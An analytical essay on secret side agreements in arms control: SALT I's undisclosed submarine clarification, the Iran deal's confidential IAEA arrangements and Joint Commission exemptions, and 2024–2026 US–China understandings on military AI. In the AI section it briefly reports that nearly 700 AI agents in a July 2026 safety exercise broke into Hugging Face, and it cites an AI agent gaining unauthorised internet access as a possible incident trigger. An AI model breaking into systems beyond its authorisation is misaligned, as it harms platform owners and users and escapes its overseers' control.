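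An editor at the Office of the Historian later described the messages between Smith and Kissinger as often "a dialogue of miscommunication". The table of contents of a history of superpower summits, in the Reagan Library's collection, similarly lists the results of the Moscow meeting as "Substantial Achievement Marred by Considerable Confusion".

### Deciding what Congress would see

In early June, Kissinger met officials from the main departments in the White House Situation Room to decide what to send to Congress. The *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* show that they also had to work out what they had agreed to.

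American officials disagreed about when the Soviets had to start dismantling old missiles. Smith (1972) had reported from Helsinki on a provisional text under which dismantling would begin by the time a replacement submarine went on sea trials, but it was unclear which submarine counted as the first replacement. Paul Nitze, a member of the delegation, thought the Soviets had to begin replacing old launchers at once, based on a comma and the word "the" in the Russian version. Others wanted to wait until the 741st launcher went to sea, or to count from the next submarine to enter construction. Kissinger said the record of his Moscow talks supported either of the first two readings. Smith warned against telling Congress that dismantling would start immediately, because senators would then accuse the Soviets of cheating from the first day.

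They also discussed how much to disclose. The agreements came with statements that both delegations had initialled and others that only one side had made. Smith did not want to submit "a great mass of material", since the more Congress learned, the more it would ask. Kenneth Rush, the deputy secretary of defense, preferred to "bury" the one-sided statements in a covering letter. The group decided to list every initialled statement and to avoid calling the package comprehensive.

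The Soviets had claimed a right to extra submarines if Britain and France built more, and the United States had rejected the claim. Kissinger wanted to tell the NATO allies soon, arguing that it was better to be honest than to have the claim leak and be "accused of duplicity". He was not as open in his own later dealings with Dobrynin on submarines.

### The clarification and the assurance

The protocol said that modern missiles on any submarine would count towards the ceilings, but it did not define "modern". At the June meeting, Nitze asked whether the Soviets could refit the G-class boats. Kissinger supposed they could put modern missiles on them as part of the 950. Bruce Clarke, a CIA official, thought this would be prohibitively expensive. A Pentagon official pointed out that the Soviets would have to dismantle land-based missiles to do it, and Kissinger called the idea absurd.

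The panel agreed to tell Moscow that the Soviets could not trade in G-class submarines for new ones. On 8 June, according to another *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger promised Dobrynin copies of clarifying statements on submarine missiles that the White House was preparing for Congress, and he delivered them the same day. The clarification thus began as an explanation for legislators, and the two men went on negotiating its wording through the back channel. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the records for 1972 to 1974 explains that this channel remained the main line between the two governments after the summit.

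In July 1972 the two governments defined a "modern" missile as a type carried by recent Soviet nuclear-powered submarines. The old missiles on the diesel boats would not count, but a missile already in use on the newer submarines would count if the Soviets moved it to a diesel boat. The wording arguably left out a new missile designed only for diesel boats. Neither government published the text. The Case-Zablocki Act, which requires the executive to report such agreements to Congress, became law the following month.

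The other undisclosed item was Nixon's private assurance to Brezhnev that the United States did not intend to replace its Titans with submarine missiles during the five years. This addressed Dobrynin's February complaint that a freeze would give the Americans time to prepare a new fleet. The published protocol still allowed the exchange.

### How many missiles were at stake

Smith's figures for the diesel boats add up to 70 launchers (60 + 10). In 1974 Jackson charged that the clarification let the Soviets have 70 more missiles than Congress had been led to expect. On his reading, the two private terms changed the balance as follows.

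| | Soviet maximum | American maximum | Soviet lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published protocol | 950 | 710 | 240 |
| With the 70 diesel-boat missiles added | 1,020 | 710 | 310 |
| With the American assurance as well | 1,020 | 656 | 364 |

The first and last rows differ by 124 missiles, 70 from the clarification and 54 from the assurance. This is the most anyone could reasonably attribute to the hidden terms, and the real effect was much smaller.

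To gain the 70, the Soviets would have had to develop a new missile for their ageing diesel submarines, and they never refitted the fleet with one. General Royal Allison of the Joint Chiefs' staff pointed out in June 1972 that the old missiles already on those boats mainly threatened American allies. The clarification did not increase the number of those old missiles.

The 54 American missiles were just as theoretical. White House notes reproduced in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) put the usable allowance at about three submarines and 48 missiles, since the standard American boat carried 16. According to the same notes, the next American submarine, then called ULMS and later Trident, could not be ready before 1978 or 1979 even with maximum effort. The Interim Agreement would expire in 1977, so Nixon gave up an option he could not have used while it lasted.

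The assurance still affected how the deal looked. Legislators who were uneasy about Soviet numbers compared 950 with 710, a gap of 240. Had they known that the president did not intend to exceed 656, the gap would have been 294. Some might have asked for something in return, or for a promise to build the submarines sooner. The hidden terms hardly changed the military balance, but Congress voted on the agreement without knowing how the president meant to apply it.

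### Jackson's charge and Kissinger's answer

Jackson was well prepared to find the discrepancy. In 1972 he had opened an inquiry into the lessons of the SALT negotiations through the Senate Subcommittee on National Security and International Operations, with a young aide, Richard Perle, on his staff. In June 1974 he was holding closed hearings on arms control for the Armed Services Committee, and on 21 June he accused the administration of making secret agreements that favoured the Soviet Union.

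Kissinger replied at a press conference on 24 June. In a recording catalogued by Michigan State University Libraries, he denies that there were any secret agreements and defends the talks as serving American interests. He argued that the clarification had closed a loophole and that the assurance only described existing American plans. He also answered Jackson's subcommittee in closed session.

Kissinger was mostly right on the substance. Without any definition of "modern", the Soviets would have had more room to argue about the diesel boats, and the Joint Chiefs had no programme that could have filled the American allowance in time. His denial that there was a side agreement is harder to accept, even if the negotiators called it an interpretation, because the two governments had negotiated wording that affected what counted under a published limit and had not given it to the legislators who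 were about to vote. Jackson was wrong to infer 70 missiles from a gap in the drafting, since those missiles did not exist.

Kissinger could probably have disclosed both terms in 1972 with little damage. The clarification was dull and technical, and he could have presented it to Congress as a Soviet concession. The assurance would have been more embarrassing, but the Pentagon's own building schedule supported it. The secrecy came from Kissinger's habit of working through Dobrynin and from reluctance to reopen numbers that Congress was already examining. It did not make possible a deal that voters would have rejected, as secrecy arguably had over the missiles in Turkey.

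### Confidential talks about public limits

SALT I also contained a secrecy arrangement that Congress knew about and approved. Each side would check the other's compliance by national technical means, mostly satellites. Both agreements forbade interference with those means and deliberate concealment that would hinder verification.

At the June 1972 meeting, officials worried that they could not tell when the Soviets had started building a submarine, because work began inside a construction hall. Gardiner Tucker of the Defense Department was confident of tracking the boats once they went to sea. A rule that counted submarines at sea trials was therefore easier to enforce than one that counted them when construction began.

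The satellites were an official secret, and officials who had just signed a ban on interfering with satellites disagreed about whether to acknowledge having any. Rush wanted to tell Congress that they existed but leave out the details. Smith agreed, calling the secret "a king without clothes for the last ten years". The Joint Chiefs and the CIA's representative wanted to keep any mention of them out of the documents. In 1978, President Carter publicly confirmed their use.

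The treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, where each side could ask the other about things it saw in satellite pictures but could not explain. Each government appointed a commissioner, and the two delegations met regularly in Geneva from 1973. They could publish their proceedings only if both agreed. In the mid-1970s the Soviets objected to shelters that American crews had put over missile silos during construction work, and the United States eventually changed them. In 1976 the Soviets admitted that they were late in dismantling old launchers to make room for new submarine missiles, and promised to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until they had caught up.

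A public accusation in either case would have made it harder for the accused government to correct the problem without seeming to confess. Privacy also let both sides discuss evidence without publicly revealing how they had collected it. This privacy drew less objection than the submarine terms because Congress knew the limits the commissioners were applying, had approved the treaty that set up the commission, and could summon the American commissioner. On 25 September 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned Robert Buchheim, then the commissioner, and his predecessor Sidney Graybeal in a secret hearing, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*. The committee published a declassified record six weeks later.

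Critics were not satisfied. In *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, contrasted the "euphoria of 1972" with the scepticism that followed, which it attributed partly to allegations that the Soviets had exploited the agreements. Because the talks were private, outsiders found such allegations hard to judge. Officials who had staked their reputations on an agreement had a reason to accept a weak explanation, and outsiders could not tell when they had done so.

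The most serious complaint, however, concerned a gap in the public text that no commission could have filled. The Interim Agreement barred converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the two sides never agreed on a definition of "heavy". According to White House notes at the Ford Library, the United States announced its own definition, any missile "significantly" larger than the existing light ones. It never told the Soviets what "significantly" meant, and they rejected the statement. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, nevertheless wrote to Jackson that the Soviets could enlarge their light missiles by only about 30%. When they deployed the much larger SS-19, many Americans saw a violation, though the Soviets had never accepted the limit. The open statement had misled Congress at least as badly as the hidden clarification had, and it concerned far more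 powerful missiles.

### What Congress asked for next

Congress had begun to demand better terms before it knew about the private ones. When it approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it added an amendment by Jackson calling for equality in the next treaty. In *The United States and SALT*, a 1979 broadcast kept by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs recalled that the imbalance in SALT I had deeply concerned him and that he had supported the agreement only because Nixon promised to modernise American forces. These objections concerned the published ceilings, so the 1974 exposure of the private terms cannot have caused them.

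It did strengthen Jackson's position at a bad time for the administration. The next agreement was to be a treaty, which would need two-thirds of the Senate, and the Pentagon's historians report that senior officials regarded him as the key figure. Correspondence in the Ford Library shows that under President Ford he was still asking Kissinger to testify about SALT. The administration could no longer expect him to accept a summary of what the two sides had agreed to.

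The SALT II treaty of 1979 set equal overall ceilings, as Jackson had demanded. The two governments published it with many agreed statements and common understandings, and with figures for each side's forces. They may have added this detail because an undefined word had caused trouble earlier, but the quarrel over heavy missiles gave them an equally good reason. The Senate never voted on SALT II, because Carter asked it to suspend consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

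## The confidential documents around the Iran nuclear deal, 2013–2018

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. They published the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with its annexes. Several related papers, which American opponents called "secret side deals", stayed confidential. A careful reader of the published texts could still learn that these papers existed or would exist, and that outsiders would not see them, whereas Congress had known nothing of the private SALT clarification in 1972.

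### From Oman to Vienna

The agreement grew out of a back channel in Oman. In late February 2013 the six powers met Iranian negotiators in Almaty, Kazakhstan. Two members of the American team then flew secretly to Muscat, the Omani capital, and joined two colleagues from Washington at a beachfront villa. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led the group, and Jake Sullivan, an adviser to Vice President Joe Biden, was part of it. Al-Monitor's *Burns led secret US back channel to Iran* (2013) disclosed Burns's role that November, and Al-Monitor later described the villa. Burns travelled in unmarked government planes and kept his whereabouts off the State Department's public schedules, according to the introduction to an interview on the Carnegie Endowment's website (2015).

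Both governments were hiding the talks from people at home. Iran's president was still Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a hardliner, and the two countries had no diplomatic relations. The earliest meetings dealt mostly with arranging higher-level ones, as The New Daily's *How it happened* (2013) recounts, but the Americans came away believing that the Iranians had some authority from the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Hassan Rouhani learned of the talks only after he won the June 2013 presidential election, when Ali Akbar Salehi, then foreign minister, told him. "Rouhani was in disbelief," Salehi recalled in an interview quoted by Al-Monitor (2015).

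A senior American official told ABC News (2013) that Burns and Sullivan had met with the Iranians at least five times since March. Washington told its negotiating partners and Israel only in September, according to Gulan Media's *Secret US-Iran Talks Paved Way for Nuke Deal*, though Israeli officials said they already knew.

The main concession the Americans explored in Oman was letting Iran continue to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, to a few per cent for most power stations and to about 90% for a bomb. The talks were secret, but the concession became public in the interim agreement of 24 November 2013, under which a final settlement would include an enrichment programme with agreed limits.

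In January 2014 the parties settled how to carry out the interim agreement, and an Iranian negotiator revealed that they had put the technical details in an unpublished, informal "nonpaper". The White House published a summary and let members of Congress read the text. Negotiators extended the interim agreement twice that year, reached a framework in Lausanne in April 2015 and completed the final agreement in Vienna on 14 July.

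### What the published agreement required

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Level of enrichment | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg, measured as uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| Centrifuges (enrichment machines) in use | 5,060 of the oldest type, at Natanz | 10 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No uranium enrichment | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | Continuous | 20 years |
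| Monitoring of uranium from mines and mills | Continuous | 25 years |

American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, would check compliance. Its inspectors could also ask to enter places that Iran had not declared. If Iran and the IAEA could not settle a request within 14 days, it went to the Joint Commission, made up of Iran, the six powers and the European Union. The commission had seven days to advise, by a vote of at least five of its eight members. Iran then had three days to comply, so inspectors could wait up to 24 days in total.

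### The arrangements on past work and Parchin

On the day of the Vienna agreement, Iran and the IAEA signed and published a "road-map" for settling questions about Iran's earlier research on nuclear weapons. It mentioned two "separate arrangements" without giving details. One covered the outstanding questions in general, and the other covered Parchin, a military base near Tehran. The agency suspected that Iran had tested explosive triggers for nuclear weapons there, according to CBS News' *IAEA chief defends controversial Iran inspection technique*.

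Only Iran and the IAEA held the final texts of the arrangements. Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in August 2015 that she had seen provisional versions. By then two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Mike Pompeo, had visited the IAEA in Vienna and learned that Congress would not receive the arrangements. They had also begun to attack them as secret side deals. On 19 August the Associated Press described a draft of the Parchin arrangement under which Iranians would take the samples, and opponents concluded that Iran would inspect itself.

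Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, rejected this the next day. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin* (Amano, 2015), he said he had a legal obligation not to publish the arrangements, "the same obligation I have for hundreds of such arrangements" with other states.

The agreements under which the IAEA inspects require it to protect what it learns, because inspectors see factory layouts, flows of material and security routines that would be useful to a commercial competitor, a thief or an enemy air force. If the agency gave one state's papers to the US Congress, other states would have a reason to show it less. Iran also feared that inspections would expose its nuclear scientists, which fits Coe and Vaynman's account of inspections that reveal too much. Assassins had killed several of the scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iranian officials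 accused the agency of leaking names.

The critics' best reply is that the Parchin arrangement was mostly about inspection methods. A rule about who takes the swipe samples is harder to use against Iran than a floor plan, which could help an attacker. Legislators could not judge whether the investigation would be strict without knowing how the agency meant to conduct it.

### What the sampling showed

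The agency's own experts normally take environmental samples, which pick up particles of soil, air or dust. At Parchin in September 2015, Iranian technicians took the samples instead, by wiping surfaces. Diplomats said Iran had made this a condition of any investigation there, according to AP's *UN agency* (2015).

Tero Varjoranta, Amano's deputy for inspections, listed the precautions in an Associated Press report that the blog Uskowi on Iran (2015) relayed. Video and still cameras recorded the work, satellite positioning tracked it, the agency had agreed where the technicians would take samples, and colleagues reviewed the process. Amano (2015) said in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* that the agency could confirm the samples were authentic.

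Accounts conflict on whether inspectors watched the sampling at Parchin in person. Western diplomats told Reuters that IAEA experts at the site would observe and oversee it (Lincoln Daily News, *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site*). Iran's atomic energy agency said that no IAEA experts were physically present (Los Angeles Times, *UN agency*, 2015). *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank that follows nuclear programmes, also describes inspectors directing the sampling without being present. Amano's phrase, "under our responsibility and monitoring", is consistent with either account.

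They also differed over how unusual the procedure was. Amano said that the agency had let other governments' representatives help with such work in certain circumstances. Olli Heinonen, who had once held Varjoranta's job, knew of no other country under investigation for possible weapons work that had collected its own samples. Both statements can be true, because most governments that help inspectors are not under investigation.

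Iran's earlier work at the site was a bigger obstacle to verification than the choice of who took the samples. Amano entered the building on 20 September, the first visit by anyone from the agency, and found it empty and recently renovated. IAEA (2015) reported that satellites had shown activity there since February 2012 that had probably undermined verification. Inspectors taking the samples themselves would have had to wipe the same renovated walls.

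The agency published its results in December. The samples contained two particles of uranium that seemed to have been chemically processed, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material in the building. But the sampling and the satellite pictures did not support Iran's claim that it had used the building to store chemicals for explosives. The agency also concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and that some work had continued until 2009. Its board then closed the investigation.

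The charge that Iran would be allowed to clear itself was wrong, since samples taken by Iranians helped to contradict Iran. Heinonen's complaint is still valid, because the agency accepted an unusual procedure to get access at all. The arrangement dealt with Iran's past activities, so neither point is evidence about whether Iran kept the new limits on enrichment. The arrangement could have set a weak precedent for other military sites, and it was reasonable for Congress to ask about this.

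### The long-term enrichment plan

Iran also gave the IAEA a plan for its enrichment programme after the deal's first decade. The published agreement said that Iran would submit this plan with its confidential declarations to the agency. Governments involved in the talks knew what the plan contained, and American officials later said that they had briefed interested members of Congress.

The Associated Press (AP) obtained the document from a diplomat in July 2016. The AP reported that Iran would begin replacing its 5,060 old centrifuges in January 2027 with 2,500 to 3,500 newer ones, some up to five times as efficient. At that efficiency, 2,500 new machines would do the work of 12,500 old ones, about two and a half times the permitted capacity. The AP calculated that the time Iran needed to make material for a bomb could fall to six months or less while the limits on purity and stockpile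 size still had four years to run.

Critics took this as proof that the deal was weaker than the administration had claimed. The plan had no bearing on compliance, since it described what Iran would be allowed to do and none of it could happen before 2027, but it mattered for judging what the United States had gained from the deal. Obama had been frank about the general direction, saying in a radio interview in April 2015 that by the thirteenth to fifteenth years Iran's breakout time might have shrunk "almost down to zero". But legislators lacked the schedule, including how soon after the tenth year Iran's enrichment capacity would begin to grow. Those who asked could get a briefing, but that was a poor substitute for a document that all of them could read before voting.

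### The Joint Commission's decisions

The Joint Commission settled questions about what the agreement meant in practice. One of the published annexes made the commission's work confidential unless its members decided otherwise. On 1 September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security, citing officials from governments that took part in the negotiations, said the commission had secretly exempted Iran from some limits.

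According to the institute, the commission had exempted from the 300 kg limit some enriched uranium that was in waste or stuck to laboratory equipment. It had also let Iran keep 19 "hot cells", shielded chambers for handling radioactive material, that were larger than the agreement's standard size. One official said that without such decisions some Iranian facilities would have missed the deadline of 16 January 2016, when sanctions relief began. Reuters could not verify the report independently. American officials denied the commission had loosened the agreement and said they had kept Congress informed. Senator Robert Menendez, a Democrat who had opposed the deal, said nobody had briefed him on any exemptions.

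In December 2016 the parties had the IAEA publish a set of the commission's decisions, which broadly confirmed the exemptions. The exemptions' military value looks small. If Iran could not recover uranium from sludge, it could not easily feed that uranium to its centrifuges, and the published agreement had expressly allowed the commission to approve larger hot cells. But these papers affected compliance more directly than the other two sets did because, like the SALT clarification of 1972, they changed what counted toward a published limit. A reader of the agreement who saw that Iran was under 300 kg could not know that the commission had excluded some material.

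Mead argued in *The Murky Secrecy Surrounding the Iran Nuke Deal* that there was no policy reason to hide such decisions, because Iran and the other governments already knew them and only the public did not. He took the secrecy as a sign of the administration's bad conscience, but that is a guess about motive. The commission may have needed privacy for its discussions, as the American and Soviet commissioners did in Geneva. Mead seems to have been right about its decisions, though, since the parties published them in December without any obvious harm to Iran's security or to the commission's work.

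### A law that demanded side agreements

Two months before the Vienna agreement, Congress passed the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*. It required the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days of reaching it, along with the secretary of state's assessment of whether the United States could verify Iran's compliance. The secretary had to assume that Iran could conceal violations by any method the agreement did not expressly prohibit.

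Congress then had 30 days for review, or 60 if the text arrived between 10 July and 7 September. During that time, the president could not lift any sanctions that Congress had imposed by statute. The agreement needed no vote to take effect, but Congress could have blocked relief from those sanctions by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, over a veto if necessary. Afterwards the president had to decide every 90 days whether he could certify that Iran was complying and that the sanctions relief was still justified.

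The Act defined an "agreement" broadly. The definition covered political commitments as well as binding ones, "annexes, appendices, codicils, side agreements, implementing materials, documents, and guidance", and related agreements that the parties had not yet made. Congress was plainly trying to stop a president from putting awkward terms in a separate document.

The administration sent the Vienna agreement to Congress on 19 July without the two IAEA arrangements. It said it had transmitted every document in its possession, and that the IAEA and Iran owned the others. *It is not a 'side deal'*, a post on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, examined the argument that this omission broke the law. According to that argument, the statute covered the arrangements, so the review period had never begun and the sanctions had to stay in place.

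The wording supports the critics on what counts as part of an agreement. The Act requires the main agreement to involve the United States, but does not require this of related materials. It also contains no exception for papers the president lacks. The administration's practical argument is stronger, because a duty to transmit documents normally applies only to documents the president has, and Congress could hardly have meant to let the IAEA's confidentiality rules block any agreement, whatever its merits. But Sherman had read drafts, which weakens this argument. The administration could have written down what she remembered and sent it to the committees in classified form, or made Iran's consent to disclosure a condition of the deal.

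On 10 September the House of Representatives voted 245 to 186 that Obama had not complied with the Act. The Senate's resolution of disapproval failed the same day because only 58 senators voted to end debate, two fewer than needed. No court ruled on whether the review period had started, and the administration treated it as over on 17 September. That December a member introduced *HRES 553* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2015), which urged the president and the IAEA to hand over all the side agreements. The House sent it to the Foreign Affairs Committee.

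### How far secrecy led to the American withdrawal

President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, raising objections that anyone could have made from the published text. In his speech, he complained that the deal had lifted sanctions in exchange for "very weak limits on the regime's nuclear activity" (quoted in Lillis, Cohen and Holmes, *Secret US-Iran proposals reveal fragile path toward broader nuclear deal*, CNN, 2026). He also objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups.

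The timing also suggests that secrecy was a minor cause. In March 2015, before the confidential arrangements existed, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". In September every Republican senator supported the resolution of disapproval, and no House Republican voted to approve the deal. The publication of the Joint Commission's decisions in December 2016, a month before Trump took office, removed one complaint about secrecy but did not make him friendlier to the agreement.

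The public certification requirement probably did more damage than any hidden document. Every three months, it required Trump to endorse a deal he had campaigned against. He certified it twice in 2017 and refused in October, arguing that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had done. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits.

Secrecy did help the deal's opponents in smaller ways. The phrase "side deals" gave wavering legislators a procedural reason to object, and the leaked enrichment plan gave opponents specific dates to cite when they complained that the limits ended too soon. Trump's speech also cited files on past weapons work that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. In that case, Iran had hidden the information from the inspectors. The files mostly concerned the years before 2004, which the IAEA had already described, but they made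 the agency's decision to close its investigation look too generous.

Obama made the deal a political commitment rather than a treaty, which also made withdrawal easy because Trump needed no vote to leave. That choice was public too, and Republican opposition meant Obama could not have won the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty required.

### New side papers and shut doors in 2026

Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal and then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which by the IAEA's measure is enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month and again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

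In June 2026 the two governments signed the 14-paragraph Islamabad memorandum to end that war. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out its nuclear terms. Iran repeated that it would never acquire nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The two sides left enrichment to negotiations lasting up to 60 days, which they could extend by mutual consent.

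American officials had promised that "there'll be no side deals", according to The Sentinel's *United States, Iran sign framework deal to reopen Hormuz, launch nuclear talks*. Within days, Lillis and colleagues reported unpublished proposals, some of them written, which officials called "gentleman's agreements". They included some mutual understanding on whether Iran could enrich uranium at all, the most contentious question in the original negotiations. Iran had signed none of them, and the White House said nothing beyond the memorandum was final. Officials also told congressional leaders about an unpublished Iranian letter inviting the IAEA's head to resume inspections and bring American experts.

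Vice President JD Vance said it hardly mattered whether the promises were written or spoken, because the United States would reward only conduct. That is a sensible rule for deciding when to reward Iran, but it does not help legislators judge what their own government has offered. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, saw no security reason to hide the kind of technical detail made public in the 2015 agreement, and thought the secrecy was meant to spare both governments embarrassment at home.

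The Review Act was still in force, and its definition appears to cover both the memorandum and the understandings around it. On 16 June, lawmakers of both parties said they knew little about the deal, and Trump said he was willing to send it for review, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal* (2026). Congress received the text two days later. Vance nevertheless said the administration could temporarily waive sanctions without asking for approval, as 24 Chasa's *Белият дом предостави на Конгреса на САЩ копие на меморандума с Иран* reported. This seems to conflict with the Act, which bars even waivers of statutory sanctions during review. Bridgeman (2026), in *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU*, argued that Congress should repeal the Act because the alternatives were prolonging the war or ignoring the law.

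Renewed fighting damaged the memorandum far more than the disclosure of the unpublished proposals did. The ceasefire broke down two weeks after the announcement, when Washington blamed Iran for drone attacks on ships and retaliated. ProPakistani's *Iran Suspends Islamabad MoU* (2026) reports that by 18 July Iran had suspended all its commitments and accused the United States of breaking the agreement first. Yeni Şafak's *Pakistan says it has not 'given up'* reports that the talks stalled over security guarantees and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

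The promised inspections of the damaged sites did not happen either. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that the underlying breach predated the wars and concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station from 12 to 15 September but still had no access to the bombed sites, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). In a report of 13 November, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use.

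Two days later Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He added that the agency probably wanted to inspect them to assess how well American weapons had worked, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports. An inspector's measurements of the damage would be useful to a government planning another strike. Pakistan and Qatar were still mediating in late November, but Libnanews' *Iran–US* found no sign of new direct talks.

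## Unwritten American–Chinese understandings on military AI, 2024–2026

In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a television interview that Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. There may be no document recording this agreement, whereas critics of the Iran deal had complained about documents they could not read. The two countries had already put two understandings on AI in writing: a November 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons, and a September 2026 agreement to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

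### Human control over nuclear weapons, November 2024

President Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before leaving office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase the readout did not define. The official Chinese summary also included the point about nuclear weapons, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024).

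Jake Sullivan, who had taken part in the secret talks with Iran in Oman, was by then Biden's national security adviser. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before. He said he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and described the statement as a basic principle to build on. When a reporter pointed out that China had recently declined to sign a document in Seoul on keeping AI out of nuclear launches, Sullivan would not explain what had changed. He answered "No, obviously not" when asked if he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

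The promise covered only one decision, which neither government seems to have wanted to give up, so it probably required little sacrifice from either. It did not mention software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, which could strongly influence a president who still formally decides. But both governments published the promise, so neither can easily deny having made it.

### Two accounts of one agreement, September 2026

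Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Late on the last evening, the White House published the visit's results in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported the terms on AI in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). El Imparcial published that list in Spanish as *China y Estados Unidos Alcanzan Ocho Resultados y Entendimientos* (2026).

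| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The accounts agree on almost everything except the name of the technology. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, though researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese list kept "AI", and a Chinese spokesperson, asked about the White House's statement the next day, said only that China respected the Americans' "choice of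 the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

The White House probably meant the channel for super intelligence incidents to cover failures of ordinary AI systems too, since it uses "super intelligence" and "AI" interchangeably. The episode matters more as evidence about the reliability of American claims, because the White House announced that Xi had agreed to something and his government then declined to confirm it.

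Chinese officials also described commitments that were not on their own published list of eight results. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said that the two leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported that, separately from the eight results, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

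Neither government explained how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Specialists interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested some answers:

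- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.
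- Before it could share anything, each government would need a domestic system that required large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. Triolo added that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

The choice of threshold would strongly affect which incidents had to be reported. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Triolo's trigger would probably have required a message to Beijing, while Chan's might not have unless the damage was serious. A government could choose the higher threshold after an incident to avoid embarrassment, because no published rule sets a lower one.

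Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. China was near enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which complicated any cooperation.

### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad. The restrictions took effect on the day the leaders met, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

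Bessent had hinted at the subject in a speech on 10 November. Speaking about AI in general, he said he expected the new dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

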